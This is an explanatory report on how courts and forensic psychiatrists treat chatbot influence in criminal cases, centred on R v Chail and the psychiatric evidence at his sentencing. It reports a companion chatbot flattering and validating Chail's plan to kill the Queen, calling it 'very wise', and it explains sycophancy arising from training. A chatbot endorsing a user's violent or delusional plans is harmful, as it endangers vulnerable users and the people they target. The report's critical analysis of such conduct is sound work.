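# How courts and forensic psychiatrists have treated chatbot influence in criminal cases

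## Criminal responsibility, mental illness and chatbots that agree

In the 2020s, lawyers in criminal cases began to show judges and juries defendants' conversations with chatbots, sometimes to prove intent and sometimes to show how mentally ill the defendant was. Forensic psychiatrists, who advise courts on mental disorder, have had to work out what these conversations reveal about a defendant's mind. Judges have had to decide whether defendants are less to blame if a chatbot encouraged them to do what they did.

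In an English case, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, told a companion chatbot (a conversational AI made or used as a friend, partner or confidant) on 17 December 2021 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise," according to LBC's report of the court hearing, *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. When he asked whether he would be able to do it, it answered, "Yes, you will." Eight days later, a police officer found him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, according to the sentencing judge in *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail* (Hilliard, 2023). Chail pleaded guilty, so the prosecution did not have to prove what he had done. But three psychiatrists disagreed about whether he had been suffering from psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that involves delusions (fixed false beliefs held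 against strong contrary evidence), hallucinations or disorganised thinking.

### Where a mental state matters in a criminal case

Mental illness can affect a defendant's fitness to stand trial, the proof of intent, an insanity defence and the sentence. Different people decide these questions, and they consider the defendant's mental state at different times. A man may have been deluded on the day of the offence but able to follow his trial a year later, after treatment.

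Fitness concerns the defendant's condition at the time of the proceedings. In England a judge decides it without a jury, under the *Criminal Procedure (Insanity) Act 1964*, and needs evidence from at least two doctors to find a defendant unfit. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Mental Health*, lists the relevant abilities: understanding the charges, choosing a plea, challenging jurors, instructing lawyers, following the proceedings and giving evidence. If the judge finds the defendant unfit, a jury decides only whether he did the act, not whether he intended it. The court may then send him to hospital, place him under supervision or discharge him. Canadian courts use a shorter list. Clicklaw Wikibooks' *Mental Health and the Criminal Code* explains that they presume an accused person is fit, and that whoever disputes this must show that the accused cannot understand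 the proceedings and their possible consequences, or cannot communicate with a lawyer.

For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove both an act and a state of mind. In a jury trial, the jurors decide whether the defendant had the necessary intent, usually by inferring it from conduct. CPS guidance notes, however, that direct evidence exists where a suspect has recorded his thoughts in a document or an electronic message. A stored conversation with a chatbot can be evidence of that sort. The same guidance applies the rules on confessions to incriminating messages, so prosecutors must consider the sender's mental health when deciding how much weight to give a message. Illness by itself rarely disproves intent. Someone who repeatedly strikes another person because of a delusion probably still means to injure them.

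The insanity defence concerns the defendant's mental state at the time of the offence. A defendant who succeeds with it did the act but is not criminally responsible for it. In an English jury trial, only the jury can return that verdict, so the prosecution cannot simply agree to it. The defendant must show that insanity is more likely than not, and under the *Criminal Procedure (Insanity and Unfitness to Plead) Act 1991* the jury must first hear evidence from at least two doctors. Jurors may still reject that evidence. American jurors may also reject medical evidence of insanity, and one did in the trial of Lindsay Clancy, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering her three children. Levenson (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's holdout juror shows ongoing skepticism of the 'insanity defense'*, reported that the trial ended without a verdict after a single juror refused to find that Clancy lacked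 criminal responsibility, although other jurors said he had admitted doubts about the prosecution's case.

After a conviction, the judge sets a sentence that depends partly on culpability, meaning how far the offender is to blame. Mental disorder can count as mitigation, which lowers the sentence without removing guilt. English judges consider how well the offender could exercise judgment, make rational choices and understand what he was doing. Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence on such matters and then described them as assessments "for me to make". A judge can give weight to partial impairment when sentencing, while the insanity tests mostly do not allow for it. Much of the argument about a chatbot's influence therefore belongs to sentencing.

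### The legal tests

The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law (AAPL), the US professional body for forensic psychiatrists, recounts the history of the insanity defence in its *Practice Guideline for Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation of Defendants Raising the Insanity Defense*. The oldest test still in wide use dates from 1843, when an English jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tory party was persecuting him and had killed the secretary of its leader, Sir Robert Peel. The verdict caused an outcry, and senior judges then set out the M'Naghten rule. It requires a defendant to prove that he had such a defect of reason, from a disease of the mind, that he did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong.

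The CPS illustrates the first half of the rule with a person who believes he is cutting a slice of bread when he is cutting a throat. In the second half, English courts read "wrong" as "against the law", which makes the defence very narrow. A defendant who sincerely believes that an angel speaks to him through an app and blesses a killing is still sane in law if he knows that killing is a crime. The rule can also cover people with no mental illness. Epilepsy, diabetes and sleepwalking have all come within it, while a severe psychosis falls outside it unless the defendant meets one of its two conditions.

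Many American states use some version of M'Naghten. The main alternative is the "substantial capacity" test, written in 1955 by the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws. Under this test, a defendant is not responsible if mental disease or defect left him without substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was criminal or wrongful, or to keep it within the law. As AAPL explains, the impairment need not be total, and "appreciate" is broader than "know" because it includes a person's emotional understanding of what he is doing.

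The second branch of the substantial capacity test, on control, has no counterpart in M'Naghten. A defendant who said that a chatbot had worsened his illness until he could no longer control himself would have to rely on this branch. Legislators have trusted it least, because nobody can reliably tell whether a person could not resist an impulse or simply did not. The federal courts and half the states had adopted the test by the time a jury acquitted John Hinckley, in 1982, of shooting President Reagan. In response, Congress removed the control branch from the federal test in 1984, required a "severe" mental disease, and made defendants prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the English one. By AAPL's count, four states (Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Utah) had repealed the insanity defence altogether as of 2013.

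Canada's rule is similar to the M'Naghten rule. Under section 16 of the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), people are not criminally responsible for an act if a mental disorder made them incapable of appreciating its nature and quality or of knowing that it was wrong. Whoever raises the issue must prove it on the balance of probabilities. According to the legal text *Mental Disorder and Automatism*, a verdict of not criminally responsible does not automatically free the accused, unlike an ordinary acquittal. The authorities can detain him or release him on conditions for as long as he remains a significant danger to society.

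England also has a partial defence, diminished responsibility, which applies only to murder and reduces the conviction to manslaughter. Under section 2 of the *Homicide Act 1957*, the defendant must prove that he had an abnormality of mental functioning arising from a recognised medical condition, and that it substantially impaired his ability to understand his conduct, form a rational judgment or exercise self-control. The abnormality must also have caused his conduct or been "a significant contributory factor" in it. Because the illness need not be the only cause, a jury could in principle accept that a psychotic illness and encouragement from a chatbot together led to a killing and still return a manslaughter verdict. The defence would not be available to a defendant who was encouraged by a chatbot but had no recognised medical condition.

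The insanity defence is rarely raised and seldom succeeds (Knoll and Resnick, *Insanity Defense Evaluations*). AAPL estimates that defendants plead insanity in about one per cent of American felony cases, and successful pleas are rarer still. For most defendants with a troubling chat log, the log will therefore matter as evidence of intent or in arguments about the sentence.

### What a forensic psychiatrist does

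AAPL's *Ethics and Practice Resources Guidelines* defines forensic psychiatry as the application of scientific and clinical expertise in legal contexts. A treating psychiatrist wants to make the patient better and can usually begin from the patient's own account. A forensic examiner has to answer a question from a court or a lawyer, often about the defendant's state of mind on a single day months earlier. The defendant may gain from seeming ill, so the examiner must also consider malingering, the feigning or exaggeration of symptoms. The CPS tells prosecutors to check whether an expert has considered deception and why the expert ruled it out. It also warns that a doctor may be willing to assess someone for hospital admission but not to give an opinion on criminal intent. The two roles can still overlap, as they did when two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence about Chail had been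 in charge of his treatment.

Forensic examinations are unusually easy to study in Finland, where the state organises them centrally. *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* (Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 reports that the country's largest forensic hospital completed between 2018 and 2023. An examination there typically takes about two months on a hospital ward. Psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses and social workers combine interviews, cognitive tests, old medical and social records, court papers and daily observation. They judged 107 of the defendants not responsible, 120 responsible and 26 partly responsible, an intermediate category known as reduced responsibility.

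The researchers then trained a classifier on separate sections of the reports to see which predicted the examiners' conclusions. The psychiatric assessment scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The legal documents, which included the description of the crime, scored 0.56, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The examiners' conclusions evidently matched their findings about the person far more closely than the account of the offence. A chat log would presumably reach such a team among the legal documents, and would help most if someone asked the defendant about it in the interview. The study cannot show that the conclusions were correct. Lieslehto and colleagues cite a survey across 39 countries in which 79 per cent of forensic mental health professionals were concerned about cognitive bias in evaluations like these.

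In American federal trials, a psychiatrist can describe a defendant's illness to the jury, but a rule that AAPL quotes bars the psychiatrist from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime or the defence requires.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. It comes partly from how developers train language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict text. People then compare or rate its replies, and further training makes the kinds of replies they prefer more likely. Because people often like to hear that they are right, they may rate agreement highly even when it is undeserved, which trains the model to agree more often.

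A persona can add to the effect. Companion apps have the model play a character, often an affectionate partner, and contradicting the user or urging him to see a doctor may not fit that character. Chail's chatbot itself proposed a romantic role play. A reply that would be alarming as advice can fit well in a story, and it is harmless as long as the user remembers that the story is fiction.

The length of a conversation and the chatbot's memory also matter. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, and some products also store details from earlier conversations and reuse them. If a user has stated a belief fifty times, it makes up much of the text the model is working from, and the model becomes more likely to reply as if the belief were true. A friend who had listened for as long would also have other evidence, such as the user's expression, how he is sleeping and what his family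 says.

Chatbots tend to agree with users, but they sometimes push back. The one that called Chail's plan wise had told him a few days earlier that his purpose was to live. Still, agreement is clearly dangerous for people who are losing touch with reality, and clinicians have written about this at length. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles. Of the 32 that were purely conceptual, nine warned that chatbots are unsuitable for high-risk cases, especially because they may validate suicidal thoughts or delusions. These warnings are based on how the systems work and on individual cases, without new measurements. However, researchers have begun to test chatbots for delusion reinforcement, meaning replies that strengthen or elaborate a delusion the user already holds. Only seven of the 119 articles dealt mainly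 with "AI psychosis", an informal label rather than a diagnosis, for psychosis that begins or worsens during heavy chatbot use.

### Four roles a chatbot can play in a case

In a criminal case, a chatbot may have encouraged the defendant, provided practical help, become the subject of a delusion or kept a record of the defendant's thinking. All four can happen in a single conversation, but they have different legal consequences.

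A chatbot acts as an encourager when it approves of a plan or urges the user on. Courts cannot try a chatbot, so its encouragement matters either as an argument for a lighter sentence or as the basis of a claim against the company that made it. The weight of that encouragement depends a good deal on timing, because approval explains much less if the defendant formed the plan months before he opened the app than if he was still undecided when the approval came.

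A chatbot gives practical help when it answers questions about how, where or when to do something. Such help tends to count against the defendant, because asking practical questions is evidence of planning and of some grip on reality. It may also count against the chatbot's maker, since a company can try to build a chatbot that refuses to answer such questions.

A defendant may have a delusion about the chatbot itself, for instance that it is an angel or a channel to another world. The wording of its replies may then not matter much. People have long had delusions about radios and televisions, and Hilliard records that Chail, who thought the app might be an angel, also heard voices in the static of his car radio. An expert in such a case has to consider whether the chatbot made the illness worse or was only what the delusion happened to be about.

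A chat log has an advantage over most psychiatric evidence: the defendant wrote it before his arrest, when he had less reason to feign illness, and the messages are dated. Chail also kept a journal, but nobody could establish when he had written each entry, and he may have revised some to fit a particular story. A log can help the prosecution by showing months of calm preparation, or the defense by showing the defendant's mental state deteriorating over three weeks. It may also show reality testing, which means checking whether an experience or belief is real and accepting the result. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is only a program has checked, and his later messages may show whether he accepted the answer. But people invent things when they talk to companion chatbots, often because the app prompts them to, so an examiner who reads a threat in a log still has to find out whether the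 user meant it.

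## R v Chail: what the chatbot said and what three psychiatrists concluded

Chail had no previous convictions and, by his own account, no psychiatric diagnosis when police arrested him. He did not give evidence at his sentencing hearing, so the court had to infer his state of mind from what he wrote before the arrest and what he told police and doctors afterwards. His accounts changed over the following year, and some conflict. Most of the dates are clear, though, and Hilliard set them out when he sentenced him at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, on 5 October 2023.

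| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chail visits Amritsar, in India, with his family. He later says that the massacre by British troops there in 1919 angered him. |
| Early 2021 | He conceives a plan to kill the Queen. |
| February to April 2021 | He applies to the Ministry of Defence Police, the Army, the Royal Navy and the Royal Marines, partly to get close to the royal family. Nothing comes of the applications. |
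| September 2021 | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas", after one of the royal family's country houses. |
| 9 November 2021 | He buys a crossbow online. |
| 2 December 2021 | He joins Replika, a companion chatbot app, and creates "Sarai". |
| 21 December 2021 | He records a video in a metal mask, saying that he is going to assassinate the Queen. |
| 23 December 2021 | He travels to Windsor, having told his family that he is starting training with the Royal Marines. |
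| 25 December 2021 | He sends the video to about thirty people at 8:06 am. Police arrest him in the castle grounds minutes later. |
| 1 February 2022 | Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, admits him. |
| Early March 2022 | Doctors start him on antipsychotic medication. |
| 3 February 2023 | He pleads guilty. |

Chail bought the crossbow 23 days before he joined Replika, so the chatbot cannot have given him the idea. How long he had held it is less clear, because his accounts differ. He wrote in his journal that he had probably been planning the attack since late primary or early secondary school. He later told Dr Christian Brown, one of his psychiatrists at Broadmoor, that he had planned it for two or three months and that his earlier accounts had exaggerated his purpose and the length of the planning. The early 2021 date comes from his interview with the prosecution's psychiatrist,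 and Hilliard accepted it.

The day after his arrest, Chail told doctors that he had been sexually abused as a child and had heard a female voice at that age, followed some time later by three male ones. He believed that the female voice and Sarai, the chatbot on the app, were the same person, and he came to describe all four figures as angels. When he spoke of encouragement from Sarai, he could therefore have meant the chatbot's messages, which are now public, or a voice that only he had heard.

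### What Sarai replied

Replika users choose their companion's name and appearance and then chat with it. Chail and Sarai exchanged 5,280 messages, according to the Guernsey Press report *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen exchanged sex talk* (2023), or about 230 for each day he had the app. Many were sexually explicit, and they exchanged such messages almost every night from 8 to 22 December. Hilliard's remarks describe exchanges on only ten days, most of them in a sentence or two.

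Some of the replies were reassuring. On 13 December Chail asked Sarai whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it answered that it did not. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. It said this would be all right, and he replied that they might meet sooner than expected and would then be "together forever". He booked his train ticket to Windsor the same day.

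The prosecution read out more of Sarai's replies when the sentencing hearing opened on 5 July 2023. *Teen who plotted to kill Queen with crossbow at Windsor Castle* (LBC, 2023) contains the longest run of them. When Chail said he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed, that he was still a good person and that it liked the idea of assassins. He pointed out that assassins kill people, and it agreed. It called his purpose wise and said he was very well trained. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023) reproduces another exchange from an image supplied by the CPS. In it, Chail asked whether he had to try, and Sarai answered "you have to".

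In other replies, Sarai objected to Chail's own death. On 11 December it asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and Chail said that he would probably die. It replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 24 December, when he said that he would die the next day, it replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. Neither Hilliard's remarks nor the press reports contain a message in which it objected to his killing anyone else.

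Chail sometimes treated the chatbot's replies as information. He wrote in his journal that a confident-sounding voice had told him his target would be where he planned, but that Sarai had said the target would be at a castle. He seems to have weighed the chatbot's guess against a voice only he could hear, although the chatbot had no way of knowing where the Queen would be.

Chail later gave the exchange of 11 December as his reason for surrendering. In a police interview in February 2022, he said that while hiding in the castle grounds he remembered "the woman" telling him earlier in December that his purpose was to live. He said he then realised that his purpose "isn't actually to kill anyone", and he walked out towards the police. The chat log confirms when Sarai told him that his purpose was to live, but not that he was thinking about it on Christmas morning.

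There are reasons to doubt that Chail had abandoned his plan. When an officer saw him walking through the grounds and asked if he could help, Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He was still holding the loaded crossbow, and he repeated the statement after the officer drew a taser. This behaviour is odd for someone who had abandoned the plan, though less so if he expected the police to shoot him. Interviewers suggested he had given up because he could see the plan would fail, which he denied. Hilliard accepted his explanation.

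### The press account

Most reports of the sentencing gave a simpler account. The Associated Press headline was *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023). The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reported that Chail had asked the chatbot what to do about his plan and that it had encouraged him to carry out the attack.

The replies that these reports quote are genuine, and "encouraged" is a fair word for them, but Hilliard's published remarks omit the best-known ones. He records that on 17 December Chail told Sarai his purpose, but he leaves out Sarai's answer, "That's very wise", and its assurances that Chail would succeed. The remarks do include the reassurance about going early, the agreement about being united in death and the statement that Chail's purpose was to live.

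The BBC's analysis omits that last reply. Lee's live page quotes the police interview in which Chail explained his surrender, including his statement that he knew his purpose was not to kill anyone. It leaves out the sentences just before, in which he credited Sarai with the idea. Neither page reports that Chail named the chatbot as his reason for stopping.

Part of the explanation is that the prosecution highlighted the messages and shared them with journalists, as the BBC reported. The prosecutor, Alison Morgan KC, said that Sarai appeared to "bolster" Chail's resolve and "support him" (Guernsey Press, *AI chat bot encouraged Star Wars fan to attempt attack*, 2023). But she argued that Chail knew the difference between fiction and reality, and conversations in which he calmly discussed an assassination helped to show what he intended. The lines that make the chatbot look most blameworthy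 therefore reached the public through lawyers who were arguing that Chail was responsible for his actions.

The simpler story has since appeared in academic work. The legal paper *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) states that conversations with the chatbot exacerbated Chail's mental health problems. Hilliard made no such finding, though it may be true. The Dial's *The AI Accomplice* goes further, saying that a legal verdict had never before "hinged" on an alleged assassin's relationship with an AI product. Chail had pleaded guilty, so there was no verdict. His relationship with Sarai mattered to the sentence, as one part of the evidence about his illness.

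*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) also attributes to the case several replies that appear in the press reports but not in the remarks. Osler describes Chail's beliefs as a "distributed delusion", one that a person and an AI system sustain between them. On this view, Chail used Sarai both as a notebook in which he could record and develop his plans and as a companion whose approval made a private fantasy feel shared. Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often do not act on them. Osler suggests that Sarai's approval may have helped Chail to act on his, but calls the idea speculative.

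The dates count against the strongest version of this claim, because Chail had already searched for the royal family's Christmas arrangements and bought a weapon before he first messaged Sarai. Sarai's approval could still have kept him going during the last three weeks, when he might otherwise have given up. But if Sarai's messages influenced him that much, the reply of 11 December must have influenced him too, and by his own account that reply made him stop.

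### Three psychiatrists

The psychiatrists met Chail at different stages of his treatment. Dr Jonathan Hafferty was in charge of his care at Broadmoor from 1 February 2022, about a month before the medication started, until that November. Brown then took over. Professor Nigel Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, interviewed Chail for four hours on 6 March 2023, after about a year on medication. All three had the earlier records and Chail's messages to Sarai.

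**Dr Brown** concluded that Chail had autism, mild to moderate depression and, around the time of the offences, a first episode of psychosis. Chail had described figures that he could both see and hear, and all his symptoms had gone after antipsychotic treatment, although Brown found the pattern of symptoms unusual. In court in September 2023, Brown named three features of the psychosis: Chail's sense of being on a mission, his relationship with Sarai, and his identification with the Sith (the villains of the Star Wars films) and talk of a "true face" made of metal (Guernsey Press, *Windsor Castle crossbow 'assassin' admitted having 'harsh purpose'*, 2023).

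In Brown's view, Chail believed that the app put him in touch with one of his angels, and had not simply mistaken a computer program for a woman. Brown called the app "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai" and said this belief made the case unusual.

Chail told Brown that the angels never instructed him to assassinate the Queen, "just encouraged him". Brown thought that a man so lonely, depressed and suicidal would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. That opinion leaves open whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the app. Brown also thought it only "arguable" that the disorders had impaired Chail's ability to make rational choices to some extent. The planning showed that Chail had not lost that ability completely.

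Brown's evidence also suggests that Sarai's agreement on Christmas Eve that she and Chail would be together after death may have been more dangerous than praise such as the compliment about his training. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor", and Brown regarded their messages on the subject as part of a plan that was working towards Chail's own death.

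Hilliard asked Brown how a psychotic man could prepare, travel to Windsor and apologise in advance on video. Brown replied that people with psychosis commonly keep some ability to function. Asked whether the apologies meant Chail knew he was doing wrong, he said Chail was an "extremely polite person" but clearly very motivated. Morgan argued that the journal was the work of a man "grounded in reality", who could see how he looked to others. She pointed out that having a purpose, even a grandiose one, does not prove psychosis.

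**Professor Blackwood** found no psychosis and no autism. He described Chail as a socially isolated and naive 19-year-old who was angry and frustrated and lacked purpose and intimacy. Chail's twin sister had left for university in the autumn of 2020, and his grandmother had died. Blackwood thought Chail had sought a new purpose in notoriety, partly to avenge the massacre and draw attention to racism. He also thought an "omnipotent fantasy world" of Siths and video games had shaped the plan. He accepted that Chail had some depressive thoughts. In his opinion, none of this reduced Chail's culpability. Chail had planned for months and deceived people about what he was doing.

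Chail told Blackwood that he had never truly believed in the four figures, and that he heard their voices inside his head and could control them. Blackwood classed these experiences as pseudo-hallucinations, which the person recognises as unreal. He noted that the three men had disappeared before the medication started and that Chail lacked other symptoms expected in a first psychotic episode, such as disorganised thinking or blunted emotion.

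But in February 2022, before any medication, Chail had told other doctors that the voices came from outside him and that the angels really existed. Hafferty saw him again in April 2023 and still thought that his description did not fit pseudo-hallucinations. The early accounts may be the better guide if a year of treatment had led Chail to reinterpret what he had been through. But in April 2022 he had also said he thought he had made everything sound "bigger than it was" after his arrest. The early accounts were also inconsistent. Two days after the arrest, he said that he saw the figures sometimes by choice and sometimes not.

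Blackwood found very little in the chat log to suggest psychosis. "None of this speaks to me about a loss of contact with reality," he told the court, the Guernsey Press reported. He noted that many users attribute human characteristics to chatbots, and thought Chail had done the same while still recognising that he was talking to an AI. But he also thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have served to "bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions.

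Brown and Blackwood both thought that the chatbot might have strengthened Chail's resolve, but they disagreed about whether he was mentally ill. These views are compatible, because a sane person can be encouraged by a friend's approval and remain fully responsible for what he then does.

**Dr Hafferty**, who gave evidence for the defence, thought Chail was more seriously ill than the other two psychiatrists did. He diagnosed autism, at least moderate depression, and a psychosis that had developed gradually before the offences. He said that these disorders had "critically impaired" Chail's ability to rationalise his intent, control his actions and exercise judgement, whereas Brown had spoken of impairment "to some extent". Hafferty relied on what Chail had written at the time, on witness statements, and on assessments made straight after the arrest, when several doctors had agreed there was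 clear evidence of psychotic symptoms.

Hafferty was sceptical of the political motive. He thought rejection by the military, a sense of personal failure and suicidal feelings had come first, and that Chail had then built a story of revenge around them. He suspected Chail had altered parts of the journal to make it look as if vengeance had always been the aim. According to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*, he pointed out that Chail had said he was sad when the Queen died, and that an assessment at Broadmoor had found no extremism. He believed Chail wanted a heroic end and expected the guards to kill him. He was less convinced that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen, although the defence accepted that Chail had intended to.

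The two sides interpreted Chail's sexual messages to the chatbot differently. Loss of libido is a common sign of severe depression, and Morgan put it to Hafferty that Chail's daily explicit messages pointed to an active libido. Blackwood made the same point in his report. Hafferty considered the relationship itself a symptom. Chail had become emotionally and sexually involved with a chatbot, and for several months after his arrest he described it as real and said that he could see and hear it in the space around him. Hafferty told the court that he did not accept this as "normal rational behaviour of somebody using a chatbot". Both interpretations could be right, since someone can lose touch with reality without losing their libido.

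### Whether Chail knew that Sarai was a program

The sharpest disagreement was over an exchange in the week before the attack. On 18 December Chail wrote to Sarai, "You love me because it's your programming", and asked how much of it had been a lie. Sarai replied that it was an AI, "a robot through and through". Chail asked whether its love had ever been real, then said that it wasn't. The next day Sarai told him that their love was real. He then wanted Sarai to say that it loved him because it loved him, not because of its programming.

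Blackwood cited the question about programming to support his view that Chail could still tell what he was talking to. He was less firm in the witness box, taking a "neutral" position on whether Chail had realised that Sarai was artificial, according to the Guernsey Press. Morgan said that Chail had known throughout, that he was "testing" the technology to see what it could do, and that he became "very emotional" when the answers were not what he expected. Hafferty agreed that Chail had checked, but said that Chail did not accept the result and went on asserting that he and Sarai would be united after his death.

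This dispute is about reality testing, which many psychiatrists treat as central to psychosis. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, note that the 1980 edition of the American diagnostic manual defined "psychotic" as a gross impairment in reality testing. By this standard, the message of 18 December makes it harder to argue that Chail was psychotic, because he had asked a sensible question and got a true answer.

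How much the answer proves depends on what Chail believed. On Brown's account, he believed that an angel was reaching him through the app. He could believe that and still know the app was software, just as he could hear voices in the static of his car radio without doubting that it was a radio. If he had instead believed that Sarai was human, "I'm an AI" would have contradicted his delusion, and his apparent acceptance of that answer would count as insight. Much of the prosecution's evidence that he knew he was using a chatbot is compatible with the delusion Brown described.

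The check was also poor because Chail was asking Sarai to settle his doubts about Sarai. It gave him one answer on the 18th and a much more comforting one on the 19th. Five days earlier it had told him that it did not think he was mad or delusional. A friend would probably not have changed his mind overnight about whether he was a robot. Someone who wanted to believe in Sarai could keep asking until he got the reply he wanted, and the log for those two days seems to show Chail doing this.

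Morgan also relied on a line in the journal in which Chail called himself a "delusional mad bastard", and Blackwood too saw it as a sign of insight. Osler's paper gives a reason for caution about that inference. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers described patients with delusions as having a double orientation, to their psychotic world and to ordinary life, and they usually act in line with shared reality. If so, a patient may know how his beliefs sound to others and still hold them.

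Hafferty's side of the argument also has a weak point. Nielsen and Osler warn against treating strong feelings for a chatbot as psychosis, since people can fall in love with one and remain anchored in shared reality. Companies design these products to produce attachment. Chail's distress on learning that Sarai was a robot, and his wish to hear that its love was real, are therefore not good evidence of illness by themselves. His expectation of meeting it after death is much better evidence. He still held that expectation after the conversation of 18 December, and repeated it on the 22nd and on Christmas Eve. The journal he tried to email to his sister in the early hours of Christmas Day ends with declarations of love to Sarai and to God.

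Hilliard saw merit in Hafferty's argument and found that Chail's belief about the angel was a delusion. That finding is consistent with the question about programming. Nielsen and Osler object that the idea of reality testing encourages people to think of psychosis as either present or absent, and Hilliard himself thought that Chail's condition had fluctuated. Chail may have understood clearly on 18 December what Sarai was, and lost that understanding again by the 19th.

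## R v Chail: how the judge divided illness from blame

Because Chail had pleaded guilty, the psychiatrists' disagreement affected only his sentence. Hilliard agreed with the two Broadmoor doctors that Chail had been psychotic when he entered the castle grounds. But he found that Chail still bore significant responsibility, because Chail had formed the plan before becoming ill.

### The plan before the illness

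Hilliard started with the job applications of early 2021. Chail had told Blackwood that he made some of them to get close to the royal family, and Hilliard was "sure" this was true. Chail knew his own reasons, and the judge thought he had no wish by March 2023 to make the plan look older than it was. Hilliard was also sure that Chail was not psychotic when he applied. He was able to work, lived at home, and was not causing the concern that someone losing touch with reality might be expected to cause. Hafferty's evidence for the defence supported this.

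Mr Justice Hilliard accepted that Chail had become psychotic by 25 December. He gave weight to three of Chail's beliefs: that his purpose in life was to avenge injustice, that he was or was becoming a Sith Lord called Darth Chailus, and that he could communicate through the chatbot with Sarai, whom he would join after death. Chail had wanted to be buried in his Sith costume and would not let hospital staff take it off him. The judge also rejected the idea that Chail could control when Sarai appeared, reasoning that he would then have had no reason to be distressed at the prospect of her disappearing.

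The judge could not say exactly when the psychosis began. He thought it began in September 2021 at the earliest, but noted that psychosis has degrees and that mental disorder can fluctuate. In the months that followed, Chail tried to get a firearm, bought the crossbow and practised with it. Brown and Hafferty thought he was already psychotic during these preparations.

Even so, Hilliard concluded that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness". The psychosis had developed gradually and attached itself to concerns Chail already had. Chail sometimes had insight into his condition, never became incoherent or disorganised, and hid what he was doing from other people.

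Much of this depends on Chail's own account of when he formed the plan, and some of what he told Brown does not fit. He said he had planned for two or three months, which would mean he started close to the earliest date for the psychosis. He also thought he began to believe he was a Sith Lord in about April 2021, when the Army rejected him. If that belief was already a delusion, the illness began well before September. The judge did not address either statement in his conclusions.

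The dates of Chail's applications are firm, but the evidence of his reasons for making them is weaker. He wrote in his journal that he had chosen the Grenadier Guards to get closer to his target, but he may have revised the journal later. He also said that other entries had made him think he wanted to protect people or serve his country, then denied that this was his reason. Hilliard's order of events is still more likely than one in which the illness came first, because three sources (the journal, the interview with Blackwood and part of what Chail told Brown) connect the applications with the plan, but it is less certain than the word "sure" suggests.

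The judge also found that Chail had autism, although Blackwood disagreed. The doctors at Broadmoor had observed him for much longer than Blackwood's four hours. Autism mattered mainly because it could have made a psychotic episode more likely. Chail's depression, which Hilliard put on the border between mild and moderate, had made him more willing to accept that he might die.

### No separate reduction for encouragement

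Hilliard treated the chatbot mainly as part of Chail's illness. He thought it reasonably possible that Chail's childhood imaginary friends had returned in a different form as he lost touch with reality, and that the app seemed to give him access to one of them, an angel. This delusion helped to establish that Chail was psychotic, and so helped to reduce his sentence.

The judge did not find that Sarai's encouragement had contributed to the offences. Brown and Blackwood both thought it might have strengthened Chail's resolve, but Hilliard reported those opinions only in his summary of the evidence. In his own conclusions, he described only one of Sarai's replies as affecting Chail's behaviour. Sarai told Chail that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard said this led Chail to abandon the plan.

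The sentencing remarks contain no finding that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the judge made one. Krook also wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace, so the paper is not a reliable guide to the facts.

Krook argues that a person who had sent Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, someone who encourages or helps another person to commit a crime. Very little encouragement is enough. In a 1997 case, the Court of Appeal gave the example of a man who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". Calling an assassination plan "very wise" is at least as encouraging. But an accessory must also intend to encourage or assist the crime, and the law does not recognise a chatbot as having intentions.

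Even if Sarai had been a person, her guilt would not have reduced Chail's, and the court would have had two offenders to sentence. It is therefore less surprising that the judge did not reduce the sentence for encouragement alone. A court might still be lenient towards a young or lonely offender whom somebody else had pressured into a crime, but Chail had chosen his target before he started talking to Sarai.

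*Manipulation and the AI Act* presents Chail's case as one in which illness and a chatbot both contributed to his conduct, and notes that contributory negligence did not arise because the case was criminal. Under that civil rule, a court reduces a claimant's damages to reflect the claimant's share of the fault. Hilliard did not have to divide fault in this way, because he was sentencing Chail and the company behind Replika was not a party to the case.

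### The sentence in months

Chail had admitted three offences: attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, having an offensive weapon, and making threats to kill. Hilliard worked out the sentence for each offence in stages. The figures below are in months.

| Stage | Count 1: injuring or alarming the Sovereign | Count 2: offensive weapon | Count 3: threats to kill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal maximum | 84 | 48 | 120 |
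| After allowing for age, remorse and no previous convictions | 80 | 42 | 96 |
| After the reduction for mental disorder | 66 | 35 | 80 |
| After the reduction for pleading guilty | 44 | 23 | 53 |
| Final sentence, after totality | 44 | 16 | 48 |

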